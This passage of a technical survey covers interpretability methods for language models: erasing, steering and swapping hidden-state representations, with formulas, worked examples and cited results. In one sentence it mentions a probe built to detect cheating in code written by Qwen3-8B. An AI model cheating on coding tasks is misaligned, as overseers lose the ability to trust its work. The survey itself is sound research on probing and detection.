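This is weak evidence for a general claim because it compares only six properties, and the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.8 to 0.8. Accuracies for properties with two classes also can't be compared directly with accuracies for properties with 45. The damage increased without exception with the number of directions removed, which ranged from 22 to 738, so the results partly measure how much of the hidden state INLP deleted. For grammatical relations, removing random directions did almost as much harm.

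Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties. Their table of word-prediction accuracy includes these results:

| Property | INLP | Random, same size | LEACE | Random, same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
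| Part of speech, broad | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

With INLP, random removal did more harm than removing the property in two of the three cases, so those drops can't be attributed to losing the property. Removing the property with LEACE always did more harm than random removal, but the drops were much smaller than with INLP. For grammatical relations, the drop was seven points with LEACE and 85 with INLP.

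The layer where a probe scores best may be the wrong place to test whether the model uses the information. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word BERT had to predict, removing information about broad part of speech did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could extract that information accurately only towards the last layers. In Jiang's pretrained models, too, probes did best several layers after the one where deletion did the most damage.

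### How complete and how selective is the removal?

An ideal edit would be complete, leaving no trace of the fact, and selective, leaving everything else intact. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured how well edits to BERT met both criteria. BERT had to choose between "locks" and "lock" after a phrase such as "the boy with the keys". The edits targeted whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural, and were meant to preserve the number of the other noun ("keys").

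They checked the edited states with validation probes, trained on separate data in which the two properties were independent. If the fact has really gone, they argue, the validation probe should give "singular" and "plural" a probability of 0.5 each. For a fact with two values,

completeness = 1 − 2|*p* − 0.5|

where *p* is the probability the probe gives to "singular". If *p* is still 0.9 after the edit, completeness is 0.2. Selectivity is 1 minus the change in the probe's probabilities for the other property, divided by the largest change possible. If the probability of "plural" for "keys" falls from 0.9 to 0.7, selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.9 = 0.78. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, here 0.32, which is low because an edit has to do well on both.

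At BERT's last layer, with each method at its best setting, the scores included these:

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

RLACE searches for the smallest subspace whose removal stops a linear probe from reading the fact. AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but reverses the fact instead of deleting it, moving the hidden state to the other side of the probes' decision boundaries so that "singular" becomes "plural". Canby and colleagues conclude that removing a fact is far less reliable than changing it to its opposite, and that removal may not be an effective way to test whether the model uses the fact.

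But the low scores for removal may come from the measurement. The validation probes were trained only on ordinary hidden states, where the subject is always singular or plural, so they may give confident but meaningless answers on states from which number has been removed. Canby and colleagues raise this possibility. A new probe trained on the edited states would show whether the subject's number is still there. Their experiments also covered only one older model and one kind of question, and did not include LEACE.

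### When nothing changes

If the answers stay the same after an ablation, the model may not use the fact, the edit may have left the fact readable, or the model may have another way to get it.

One such route is through other tokens. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studied how a model's answer to one question affects its answer to the next. In 19 models, removing a single direction at every token left at most 15% of this effect, while removing a random direction left at least 75%. Removing that single direction only at the token of the first answer left 16% to 88%, because the information had already reached later tokens. For the spatial questions, deleting the relation at "cat" might likewise have little effect if the model has already copied it to the full stop.

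Later layers can also rebuild a fact after it has been removed. When Elazar and colleagues removed each word's broad part of speech at one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. *LEACE* addresses this by erasing the fact at every layer in turn, fitting each edit to the hidden states that the earlier edits produce.

Finally, the rest of the network can compensate for a missing part. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer during factual recall, another had a larger effect on the output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this compensation in models of many sizes, but it was usually incomplete and left a small change in the logits. An ablation can therefore reduce the answer margin without changing accuracy, so measuring both is useful.

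Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation is already present before a component is removed, so removal doesn't have to trigger it. Suppose one neuron adds 5 to the margin of the right answer, and a later neuron opposes it in proportion, subtracting 2. The margin is 3. Neutralising the first neuron also removes the opposition, so the margin falls by 3 and the neuron seems to have added only 3 instead of 5. In four models judging true and false statements, the researchers tested 81 later components and found that 52 opposed the main signal in this way, while 16 reinforced it. They had picked components linked to words about truth, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

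In this example, the drop of 3 still correctly measures how much the answer depends on the neuron after the rest of the model has responded. Compensation by the rest of the model hides the neuron's use only when it is nearly complete. Before taking a null result seriously, a researcher should show that newly trained probes fail on the edited states, at later layers and at other tokens, and that a positive control changes the answers in the same setup.

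### When the answers get worse

If a model answers less accurately after a fact's representation is removed, the cause may be other information that was removed along with it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows that even under favourable conditions, probes give some weight to features that merely correlate with their target, so removing what a probe detects can remove those features too.

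Better erasure methods such as LEACE can also remove information that is only correlated with the relation. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, one for the relation (1 for "left", −1 for "right") and one for order of mention (1 if the object comes first, −1 if second). If the two agree in 90% of descriptions, the average state is (1, 0.8) for "left" and (−1, −0.8) for "right". LEACE turns the typical "left" state (1, 1) into (0, 0.2). It has to shrink the second number because a linear probe could otherwise guess the relation from the order. A model that answers only from order of mention would lose most of its signal, and the ablation would wrongly make it look as if the model uses the relation. If order and relation are independent in the descriptions used to fit the edit, LEACE doesn't change the second number.

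Another check is to restore the removed information and measure how much accuracy recovers. Elazar and colleagues did this by appending the correct label to the edited states and retraining the output layer. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues ran the same test for grammatical relations, accuracy recovered to 87% after INLP and to 97% after LEACE, so INLP had destroyed more information that the label couldn't replace. However, Elazar and colleagues found that retraining raised even the unedited model's accuracy by three or four points, so a full recovery is weaker evidence than it seems that the label replaced everything the edit removed.

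Performance can also drop too far for the missing information to explain. When *LEACE* erased part-of-speech information at every layer of Pythia-6.9B, the model's loss rose from 0.64 to 3.57 bits per byte of text, while erasing random subspaces raised it only to 0.66. But a predictor that uses only token frequencies would have a loss of 2.66. A model missing only part-of-speech information should do at least that well, so some of the damage must have another cause. In LLaMA-7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73, still below the 2.90 for token frequencies, so the missing part-of-speech information could more easily explain the increase.

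The most useful comparison for the spatial questions is with other questions about the same scene. Removing the representation of "left of" should reduce the margin for "What is left of the cat?" much more than for "What is above the cat?"

### Which parts of a probe affect the answer

A probe's direction may combine several things, only some of which the model uses. Tiwari and colleagues separated them with a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

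*h* ≈ Σ *fᵢdᵢ*

Each entry in the dictionary, called a feature, has a fixed direction *dᵢ*, and *fᵢ* measures how active it is on the current input. Most features are inactive on any given input. Ablating a set of features means subtracting *fᵢdᵢ* for each one from the hidden state. The dictionary had 16,384 features for one layer of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The prompt told the model to answer "True" or "False" *incorrectly*.

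Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by |*w*·*dᵢ*|, each feature's alignment with the truth probe, and separately by the gradient, which estimates how much a small change in *fᵢ* would change the difference between the "True" and "False" logits. The overlap described earlier, 12 of the top 100, is small, but chance would give fewer than one. Ablating features that ranked high on both measures flipped at least twice as many answers as ablating features that ranked high only on probe alignment.

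The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the edits hadn't simply broken it. The size of the edit doesn't explain the difference, because the 16 features most aligned with the probe accounted for 13.9% of the hidden state's length and the 16 shared features for only 5.7%.

The contrast was smaller in a stricter test, in which Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half. Ablating the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, and ablating the probe-only features flipped 8.5%. Alignment doesn't measure whether a feature is ever active, which explains part of the probe-only features' weak effect. Ablating a set chosen by both alignment and activity flipped 17.6% of answers, almost as many as removing the whole probe direction (18.1%). A probe can therefore help researchers find features that affect answers, if they also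 consider how active those features are.

It is less clear what the shared features represent. Of 90 flips in one test, 86 went from "True" to "False". This is partly because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, but the ablation still flipped 12% of the "True" answers and only 4% of the "False" ones. Tiwari and colleagues take the consistent direction as a sign that the features control the output. The features probably do, but the same result would appear if they only made the model more inclined to write "True", whatever the statement. Comparing the margin's AUC before and after the ablation would help to settle this, because an unchanged AUC would mean that the edit had only moved the threshold.

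The main results come from one model, one layer and one task. When Tiwari and colleagues tried the method on a second case, a probe for cheating in code written by Qwen3-8B, the autoencoder preserved only 26% of the signal the probe relied on, and ablating features barely changed the probe's output on the real hidden states. A null result there would have been uninformative, so it is worth first checking how much of the probe's signal the features contain.

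### Moving the probe and the answer together

A researcher can also disable parts of the model, rather than delete what the probe found, and check whether the probe's predictions and the model's accuracy change together. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with a probe on the last layer, trained to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly. They tested eight models on mostly factual questions from several datasets. They zeroed the output of one attention or feed-forward block at a time and recorded the changes in accuracy and in the probe's average prediction.

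If the probe and the model's answers depend on the same blocks, an ablation that changes the probe's output a lot should also reduce accuracy a lot. Teplica and colleagues predicted that the fall in accuracy would equal the size of the change in the probe's output, whether that output rose or fell. Across 38 combinations of model and dataset, this prediction explained a median of 33% of the variation in accuracy between ablations. In 36 of them, it explained more than would be expected if the blocks were shuffled. Disabling random sets of about a fifth of the blocks gave similar results in all but one case.

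Teplica and colleagues conclude that models produce their answers and their uncertainty in largely the same parts of the network. The results fit this, but they could also arise because the answers and the last hidden state, which the probe uses, both depend on every block. Zeroing an early block can stop a model from writing coherent text, as the researchers acknowledge, and this would disturb both measures regardless of what the probe had found. Beating shuffled blocks is also weak evidence, because some blocks are important for nearly everything.

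If disabling a block changes both the probe's signal and the answer, then both depend on some of the same earlier computation. But the answer may not depend on the signal, because the block could affect each one separately.

Disabling a block is more informative when it harms only the probe or only the answers. If it ruins a probe for "left of" but the answers stay just as accurate, the model can answer without the representation that this probe detects. If the answers become wrong while the probe still works, the problem lies after that representation or outside it. For a content probe in a middle layer, this comparison can narrow down where to intervene.

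## Steering the representation to see whether answers follow

Removing a fact from the hidden state should make a model's answers worse, but so would general damage to that state. Steering is a more specific test, in which a researcher adds a direction to the hidden state to make it encode a different fact, then checks whether the answer changes to match.

### Adding a direction

Take the question "Is the dog to the left or to the right of the cat?" To steer the answer from "right" to "left", a researcher would go through roughly these steps:

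1. Choose a layer and a token, and compute the mean-difference direction from training descriptions: *v* = μ(left) − μ(right).
2. Find new descriptions in which the dog is on the right and the model says so.
3. Run the model on each, replace *h* with *h* + α*v* at the chosen layer and token, and run the remaining layers.
4. Record how often the answer becomes "left" and how far the answer margin moves.
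5. Push the other way on descriptions with the dog on the left, and repeat everything with random directions.

With this *v*, a strength of α = 1 moves the average "right" state exactly onto the average "left" state, so much larger values go beyond anything the model normally encounters. Many studies instead scale the push to the hidden state, as Sadeghi and Becker do:

*h* ← *h* + *a*‖*h*‖*w*

Here *w* is a direction of length 1, so *a* = 0.1 adds a vector one-tenth as long as *h*. They used a reference strength of 0.1 for two models but 0.01 for Gemma-3-12B, whose hidden states are far longer. A value of *a* that has a mild effect in one model can therefore be destructive in another.

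The choice of layer and token affects what a success would mean. At the last token of the last layer, ignoring the final normalisation, the push changes the margin between "left" and "right" by

α(*u*_left − *u*_right)·*v*

where *u*_left and *u*_right are the two words' rows in the unembedding matrix. Any direction with a positive value here favours the word "left", whatever the scene. An edit at "cat" in an early layer is more informative because it can change the answer only through the model's later computations. As with ablation, though, the edit comes too late if other tokens have already copied the relation.

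### Checking for the predicted change

If every changed answer counts as a success, edits that merely disrupt the model will count too. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore counted all changes and intended changes separately. They tested gpt-oss-20b on choosing moves in a grid described in text. Skipping a single attention or feed-forward block does not favour any particular move, but it changed up to 29.2% of the model's moves, more than any of their targeted edits to the hidden states.

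A good way to judge steering is to compare it with what the model does when the text itself changes. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, shifts the hidden state until a probe gives the value that would be correct for an altered input. It then measures how closely the steered behaviour matches the behaviour on that input. For the spatial question, this would mean comparing the steered runs with ordinary runs on descriptions that put the dog on the left. If rewriting the description doesn't change the answer, there is no reason to expect steering to change it.

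A random-direction control can match the length of the push or, as in Sadeghi and Becker's study, its side effect on neutral text:

*K* = average over neutral sentences of KL(*p*₀ ‖ *p*_T)

This measures how far the edit moves the model's next-token probabilities, from *p*₀ to *p*_T.

They used this control when steering three models towards "I don't know" on obscure factual questions. Among wrong answers that a model gave inconsistently, steering raised the abstention rate by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models, while a random direction with the same *K* raised it by 7, 9 and 1. Among wrong answers that a model kept repeating, steering raised it by only two to five points. The success rate therefore depends heavily on how close the answers already were to changing.

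Steering may have side effects on the task itself even when *K* is low on neutral text. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) steers what vision-language models report about an object's attributes and checks whether they still give the object the same name. In one comparison, steering with the paper's directions changed the name a quarter as often as steering with directions from a trained linear probe.

### What a successful push leaves open

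If a direction passes these checks, it can move the answer. The model may still not rely on it when answering ordinary questions.

Steering can change a model's answer through a part of the hidden state that plays no role in its ordinary answers. For example, the later layers might favour "left" whenever a certain number in the hidden state rises, even though that number is zero on every ordinary input. A mean-difference direction is less prone to this problem because it contains only differences that occur between real inputs. But it also contains anything that correlates with the fact in the training descriptions, such as order of mention, so steering along it may change the answers of a model that relies on order alone.

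A question-by-question correlation between positions along the direction and the margins on unsteered runs offers a further check.

### Steering a city into another country

Sakata and colleagues, in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, steered the category that a model assigns to something, such as the country a city is in. They derived their directions from how the model's own layers respond to small changes, rather than by training a classifier. For Llama 3.1 8B, the method works like this:

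1. Take the hidden state *s* at the last token of "Tokyo" in layer 12, and the average hidden state *o* over the tokens of "Japan" in layer 21, from a prompt that links the two.
2. Calculate how small changes in *s* would change *o*. Averaging over eight training examples gives a linear approximation, *o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*.
3. Run the approximation backwards to estimate what in *s* leads to "Japan": *W*†(*o* − *b*). Here *W*† is an approximate inverse that keeps only the 160 strongest directions.
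4. Average the results over places in Japan and scale to length 1, which gives *v*_Japan.

To decode a category, they pick the one whose vector has the largest inner product with the hidden state. To steer Tokyo from Japan to China, they edit its last token at every layer:

*h* ← *h* + β‖*h*‖(*v*_China − *v*_Japan)

The edit succeeds if "China" becomes more probable than "Japan". They fitted the maps on some branches of each hierarchy and tested them on others, for example fitting on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing on Asia and Africa. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B across locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics:

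| Directions | Decoding accuracy | Steering success |
|---|---|---|
| From the model's own layers | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| From a linear classifier | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Average hidden state per category | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Random, same length | – | 0.0014 |

The random directions are an easy control to beat. Sakata and colleagues kept only items that the model had answered correctly, so the original category normally starts ahead, and a random push would have to put one particular rival ahead of it. The linear classifier is a harder comparison because its directions also carry information about the categories.

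Because this filtering left only items the model answered correctly, the study can't show whether models answer better when a category is easier to decode.

The criterion for success is also fairly lenient, because the target only has to beat the original category. In a separate test with edits between categories from the same larger group, such as two countries in one region, the target came first among all the answer choices in 31.1% of cases, up from 1.0% before the edit. The edits also had the side effect of making 21% of the correct answers wrong when applied to items from a third category.

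To test whether steering changes more than the preference for one word, the researchers edited only a place's country and then asked the model about its region and continent. After an edit that moved Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, the model also favoured Northern Africa over Western Asia, and Africa over Asia. A direction that only promoted the word "Morocco" would probably not have this effect. Edits that should change the country, region and continent succeeded more often at the broader levels. The model favoured the new country over the old one in 30% of cases, the new region in 56% and the new continent in 63%.

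### The same accuracy with much less control

Steering success varied far more between models than decoding accuracy did. Decoding an organism's category from Qwen3 14B's hidden states was 80% accurate, but steering succeeded in only 12% of cases. For Llama 3.1 8B, on the same organisms, decoding was 75% accurate and steering succeeded in 53% of cases.

Sakata and colleagues chose the layers and strength separately for each model, to do well on both decoding and steering, so the gap doesn't come from using one model's settings on another. But they used the same settings across all five domains for each model, and organisms might have needed different ones.

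Steering success also depended on the prompt. The main results use multiple-choice questions, but when the researchers used plain sentences such as "Tokyo is part of", average steering success rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.47 to 0.72 in Qwen3 8B, while decoding accuracy rose by at most 0.04. Some of the rise in steering success may come from a different starting point, since the model may not get the same items right in both formats. Even so, a low steering score under one prompt is weak evidence that a model never uses the category.

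### Two attempts at control that failed

*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) starts from the finding that gamblers tend to take more risk after a loss on paper, which they could still win back, than after a settled loss. The researchers used 756 matched pairs of "settled" and "still open" prompts to compute the mean difference between the two at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B. In 91.1% of another 756 pairs, the settled version lay further along this direction.

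They then added the direction at the last token of 648 prompts that asked the model for a bet of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk rating. Pushes towards "settled" raised the average bet by 7 to 15 francs, but a push in the opposite direction also raised it, by 12 francs. The median change was zero at every strength.

With the push towards "still open", 222 of the 648 replies didn't contain exactly the two numbers requested. Steering may not have caused all of these failures, which were most common on prompts written by one model. The replies that did follow the format gave the same overall result.

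Okcu and colleagues tried to control their grid-world model's next move by editing its representations of the last 12 tokens of its reasoning. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Adding a single sentence of text saying that the model's second choice was correct had far more influence. It usually switched the model's preference, and did so in 62.5% of cases where the model gave its eventual move a probability of at least 0.95.

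However, the study decoded from these tokens how strongly the model favoured one move over the others, not which move it favoured. A nonlinear probe predicted this with a rank correlation of 0.771, compared with 0.644 for a baseline based on the length of the reasoning. A representation of how strongly the model favours a move may not be useful for changing which move it chooses. The study also decoded facts about the grid, such as whether the agent held the key, but didn't steer them in this experiment.

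### Unused, misplaced or misdirected?

At least three explanations could account for a fact that can be decoded but not steered.

The model may not use the fact for that question. Walsh and Barkett found some evidence for this in unsteered runs, where the difference along the direction within matched pairs barely correlated with the difference in bets (*r* = 0.072) or in risk ratings (*r* = 0.001). They suggest that defaults and numbers in the prompt determine the bet instead.

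But their attempt at a positive control was also weak. They asked the model directly whether each outcome was settled or still open, and steering towards "settled" raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14.0% to 19.8%. Without steering, the model answered this question correctly 52% of the time, so it could hardly report the property. Since steering barely changed these answers, it can't show much about whether the model uses the property to choose a bet. Okcu and colleagues had no positive control for steering, and they state that their null result doesn't show that the information is unused.

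The edit may also have been in the wrong place. Sakata and colleagues injected the same directions into different layers of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Layers edited | Steering success |
|---|---|
| All | 0.56 |
| 1–10 | 0.40 |
| 12–21 | 0.04 |
| 21–30 | 0.002 |

They decoded the category at layer 12, but edits from that layer onwards almost never worked, probably because later tokens had already received the information. A study that steered only from the layer where its probe did well would have wrongly concluded that the model doesn't use these directions. Walsh and Barkett tried one layer and one token. Okcu and colleagues tried several layers, but even replacing the hidden states of all 12 tokens produced the intended move in only 20.8% of cases. Much of what determined the move must therefore have reached the answer by other routes, such as attention to earlier reasoning.

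The push may also have been too weak. Walsh and Barkett argue that even a weak push should have had opposite effects in opposite directions. It might have, but they measured only the numbers the model wrote, and a small push can change the probabilities of the possible bets without changing the written number.

Finally, the probe's direction may differ from the one the model responds to. In the earlier example with the hidden state (±1 + *s*/2, *s*), a push of length 1 along the probe's direction, (1, −½), moves the number that carries the fact by only 0.89. It also lowers *s*, which makes the description look shorter. With thousands of dimensions, more of the push can go into numbers that don't carry the fact.

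Sadeghi and Becker measured this loss with a family of directions that runs from a good probe to the mean difference Δμ:

*w*_λ ∝ (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹Δμ

Σ is the covariance within the classes and *I* is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for anything that interferes with the fact, as a trained probe would, and a large λ gives the mean difference. In three models, the best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But for truthfulness, the best probe's direction moved the answer margin only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did at the same *K*. For sentiment, the two directions worked about equally well. So a failure to steer along a probe's weights is weak evidence that answers don't depend on the representation, unless someone has also tried the mean difference. Walsh and Barkett used the mean difference,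 so the choice of direction is less likely to explain their result.

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a similar failure on medical questions. It also notes that if a model packs many features into overlapping directions, adding one of them inevitably disturbs others.

### Steering towards an answer that can't be decoded

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) expected to find cases like these but mostly found the reverse. The study used function vectors, which are directions that make a model carry out a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. To compute one, Nadaf averaged the hidden state at the last token over prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average over prompts without any. Adding this vector to the hidden state on a new prompt should have much the same effect as including the examples.

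Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each task had eight phrasings, such as "The capital of France is" and "capital(France) =". Testing each phrasing's vector on the other seven gives 56 pairs per task in each model, or 4,032 in all. Most vectors that worked on their own phrasing also worked on others. In the base Llama model, accuracy on the opposites task was 0.738 when the vector came from the same phrasing and 0.744 when it came from a different one.

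To find out whether the answer was already decodable, Nadaf applied the logit lens to the models without steering. The logit lens treats an intermediate hidden state as if it were the last one:

logits at layer ℓ = *W*ᵤ LayerNorm(*h*_ℓ)

LayerNorm is the model's own final rescaling step and *W*ᵤ is its unembedding matrix, so this decoder needs no training. Nadaf counted an answer as decodable on a task if the lens ranked its first token among the top ten more than 10% of the time at some layer, and counted a task as steerable if accuracy with the vector was above 10%. The 72 combinations of task and model divided as follows:

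| | Steerable | Not steerable |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | 58 | 3 |
| Not decodable | 10 | 1 |

One of the largest gaps between steering and the lens was for capital cities in the base Llama model, where steering at layer 4 reached an accuracy of 0.880 and the lens never exceeded 0.056. Steering typically worked best in early layers, while answers became readable only in late layers, if at all. Nadaf concludes that a function vector encodes an instruction for later layers to carry out, not an answer. In support of this, applying the lens to the vectors themselves gave mostly unrelated tokens, even for tasks where steering was over 90% accurate.

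The two scores measure different things, though. For most tasks, steering counted as successful if the right answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, while the lens score required the answer's first token to come immediately. The lens's best score on capitals came at layer 32, the last layer, where its output is essentially the model's own, so the unsteered model was rarely about to produce the answer's first token. Even after steering, the lens score on capitals never rose above 0.078, which suggests that many correct replies began with some other token.

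A hidden state may also encode the answer in a form that the unembedding matrix can't use directly. Nadaf checked this with a tuned lens, which adjusts each layer's hidden state to resemble the final one before applying the matrix. The tuned lens closed only one of the 14 gaps in this part of the study, which includes 14 cases rather than ten. But Nadaf's version only rescales and shifts each number in the hidden state separately, so it can't recover information spread over a different combination of numbers.

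A small MLP probe, checked against a control task, closed five of the ten gaps in the main count. For the first letter of a word in the instruction-tuned Gemma, the lens scored 0.081 and the MLP scored 0.912, compared with 0.346 on the control task. Three of the five remaining cases concern the colours of objects. Because there are few common colours, a probe can score well on a top-ten measure by always guessing the same ten, so this test could not easily detect whether the model encoded the right one. The results therefore show only that these decoders failed, and a different one might succeed.

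The logit lens can still help predict where some kinds of steering will work. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested 24 concepts with two possible answers each, in five models. The concepts that the lens decoded best also tended to be the easiest to steer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. A trained probe was a poorer guide. In Gemma-2-2B it was over 93% accurate at every layer, including the early layers, where steering had no effect.

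Steering worked best at late layers for Billa and at early layers for Nadaf, probably because their vectors do different things. Billa's vector is the average hidden state on prompts with the target answer minus the average on prompts with other answers, so it largely represents the answer itself. At layer 22 of 26, the vector for "Paris" made Gemma-2-2B place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France", while the same kind of edit at layer 13 did nothing. An edit so close to the output can work just by raising the score of "Paris". An early edit that also changed the model's answers about the country and the nearest river would be much stronger evidence that the model uses a representation of where Big Ben is.

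## Swapping the representation between inputs

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, replaces a model's hidden state with the one from its run on another text, so the researcher doesn't have to choose how far to push the state, as they do when steering the model.

### Swapping left for right

Take the text "The dog is left of the cat. The cat is below the table" and the question "Which is on the left, the dog or the cat?" The second text is identical except that the dog is right of the cat, so the cat is on the left. The test goes like this:

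1. Run the model on the second text and save its hidden state at the chosen layer and token.
2. Run it on the original text and stop at the same place.
3. Replace the part of the hidden state that supposedly encodes the relation with the same part of the saved state.
4. Run the remaining layers, then record the answer and the margin between "cat" and "dog".
5. Make the same swap but ask "What is above the cat?" The answer should still be "table".
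6. Repeat with a second text that also has the dog on the left. No answer should change.

If the model uses this representation, step 4 should give "cat". Swapping is a more direct test of this than removal or steering, because it sets the fact to a value the model itself computed and lets us predict the specific answer the model should give.

The model could also output "cat" if the swap had carried over the second text's answer. Using a second text about other objects, such as a fork to the right of a cup, rules this out. The answer for that text is "cup", but the swapped relation still implies "cat". A failure in this stricter test is harder to interpret, since the model may encode the relation together with the objects.

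Interchange accuracy is the share of text pairs for which the model, after the swap, gives the answer that the swapped fact implies. Testing every pair is usually impractical, so researchers estimate it from a random sample, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains. If the two texts share the same relation in half of the pairs, a swap that does nothing will score 50%, because it gets all of those pairs right and none of the others. It is therefore best to report the two kinds of pair separately.

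### Whole states, subspaces and learned subspaces

Whole-state patching replaces the entire hidden state at the chosen place. Subspace patching replaces only part of it:

*h*′ = *h* + *PP*ᵀ(*h*_other − *h*)

Here *h* is the representation from the original text, *h*_other is the one from the second text, and the columns of *P* are perpendicular unit vectors. With a single direction *v*, the swap adds [*v*·(*h*_other − *h*)]*v* to *h* and leaves the part of *h* perpendicular to *v* unchanged.

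Whole-state patching is certain to work in some places. Only the last token's final hidden state feeds into the answer, so replacing it has the same effect as replacing the text. Replacing the hidden states of all tokens at one layer also has this effect, if the two texts are equally long. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves both results. Such swaps can't show where the model represents the relation, but a swap at a single token in a middle layer can help locate it.

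The direction for a subspace swap can come from a probe or a difference between class means. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns it from the effect of the swap. For each pair of texts, the researcher works out the answer *c* that the swapped fact implies, then adjusts *P* to minimise

*L* = average over pairs of −log P(*c* | original text, swapped state)

The model's own weights stay fixed. In basic DAS, the researcher has to choose how many dimensions the subspace has. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes Boundless DAS, which learns this number too.

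DAS searches for a swap that produces the desired answers, so its success is weaker evidence than the success of a direction chosen without using those answers.

### Changing the answer through an unused coordinate

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how swapping a subspace can change the answer through a part of the model that doesn't normally carry the fact. Suppose a vector inside the model has two coordinates. The first is 1 when the dog is on the left and −1 when it is on the right, but no later layer uses it. Later layers use the second coordinate, which is always 0 on ordinary texts, and the model would answer "left" if it were 1.

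The original text has the dog on the right, which gives (−1, 0), and the other text gives (1, 0). These are the results of four swaps:

| What is swapped | New vector | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | Unchanged |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | Unchanged |
| Whole vector | (1, 0) | Unchanged |
| Position along the diagonal | (0, 1) | Changes to "left" |

The diagonal direction is *v* = (1, 1)/√2. The two vectors differ by (2, 0), so their positions along *v* differ by √2, and the swap adds √2 × *v* = (1, 1). This changes the second coordinate from 0 to 1, even though the two vectors differ only in the first. The answer changes exactly as it would if the model used this vector to carry the relation, although it doesn't.

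Makelov and colleagues found a case like this in GPT-2 Small. Given "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 encode whether the repeated name, John, came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to pick the other name. Makelov and colleagues swapped the signal between this sentence and one beginning "Then, John and Mary". The right answer to both is "Mary", but the swapped signal should make the model output "John".

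They used DAS to find one direction in the hidden state after layer 8 and another inside that layer's feed-forward block, which earlier research had found to matter little for this task. The block computes a vector of 3,072 numbers and multiplies it by a matrix to get the 768 numbers it adds to the hidden state, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the larger vector have no effect on later computation. The table shows how much each swap reduced the margin in favour of the right name, where 100% means the average margin fell to zero.

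| Part swapped | Fall in margin | Answers changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block: everything | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that has an effect later | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Hidden state: everything | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the name-picking heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the learned direction in the feed-forward block cut the margin by nearly half, but swapping the whole block slightly increased it, as expected if the direction worked like the diagonal. The direction in the hidden state passed the same checks. It was also close to the direction that most affects which name the later heads attend to, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

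### Was it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that the check in the third row, which removes the part of a direction that nothing later reads, can also rule out good directions. Makelov and colleagues had illustrated their argument with a tiny network that turns an input *x* into the hidden vector (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The third number carries the input, so both sides regard it as a good direction. Swapping it from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But after Wu and colleagues remove the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output, the same swap raises the output only to 1.8.

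This result depends on the length of the direction that remains. That direction is shorter than before, but Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1, which makes the output 5 again. The diagonal between the first two numbers, which is the misleading direction in this network, leaves the same remainder and also gives 5, so the check doesn't distinguish the good direction from the misleading one. Swapping the whole vector doesn't distinguish them either, because the vector does carry the input, through the third number. The whole-vector swap is more informative in the feed-forward block of GPT-2 Small, where it did not change the output in the intended way.

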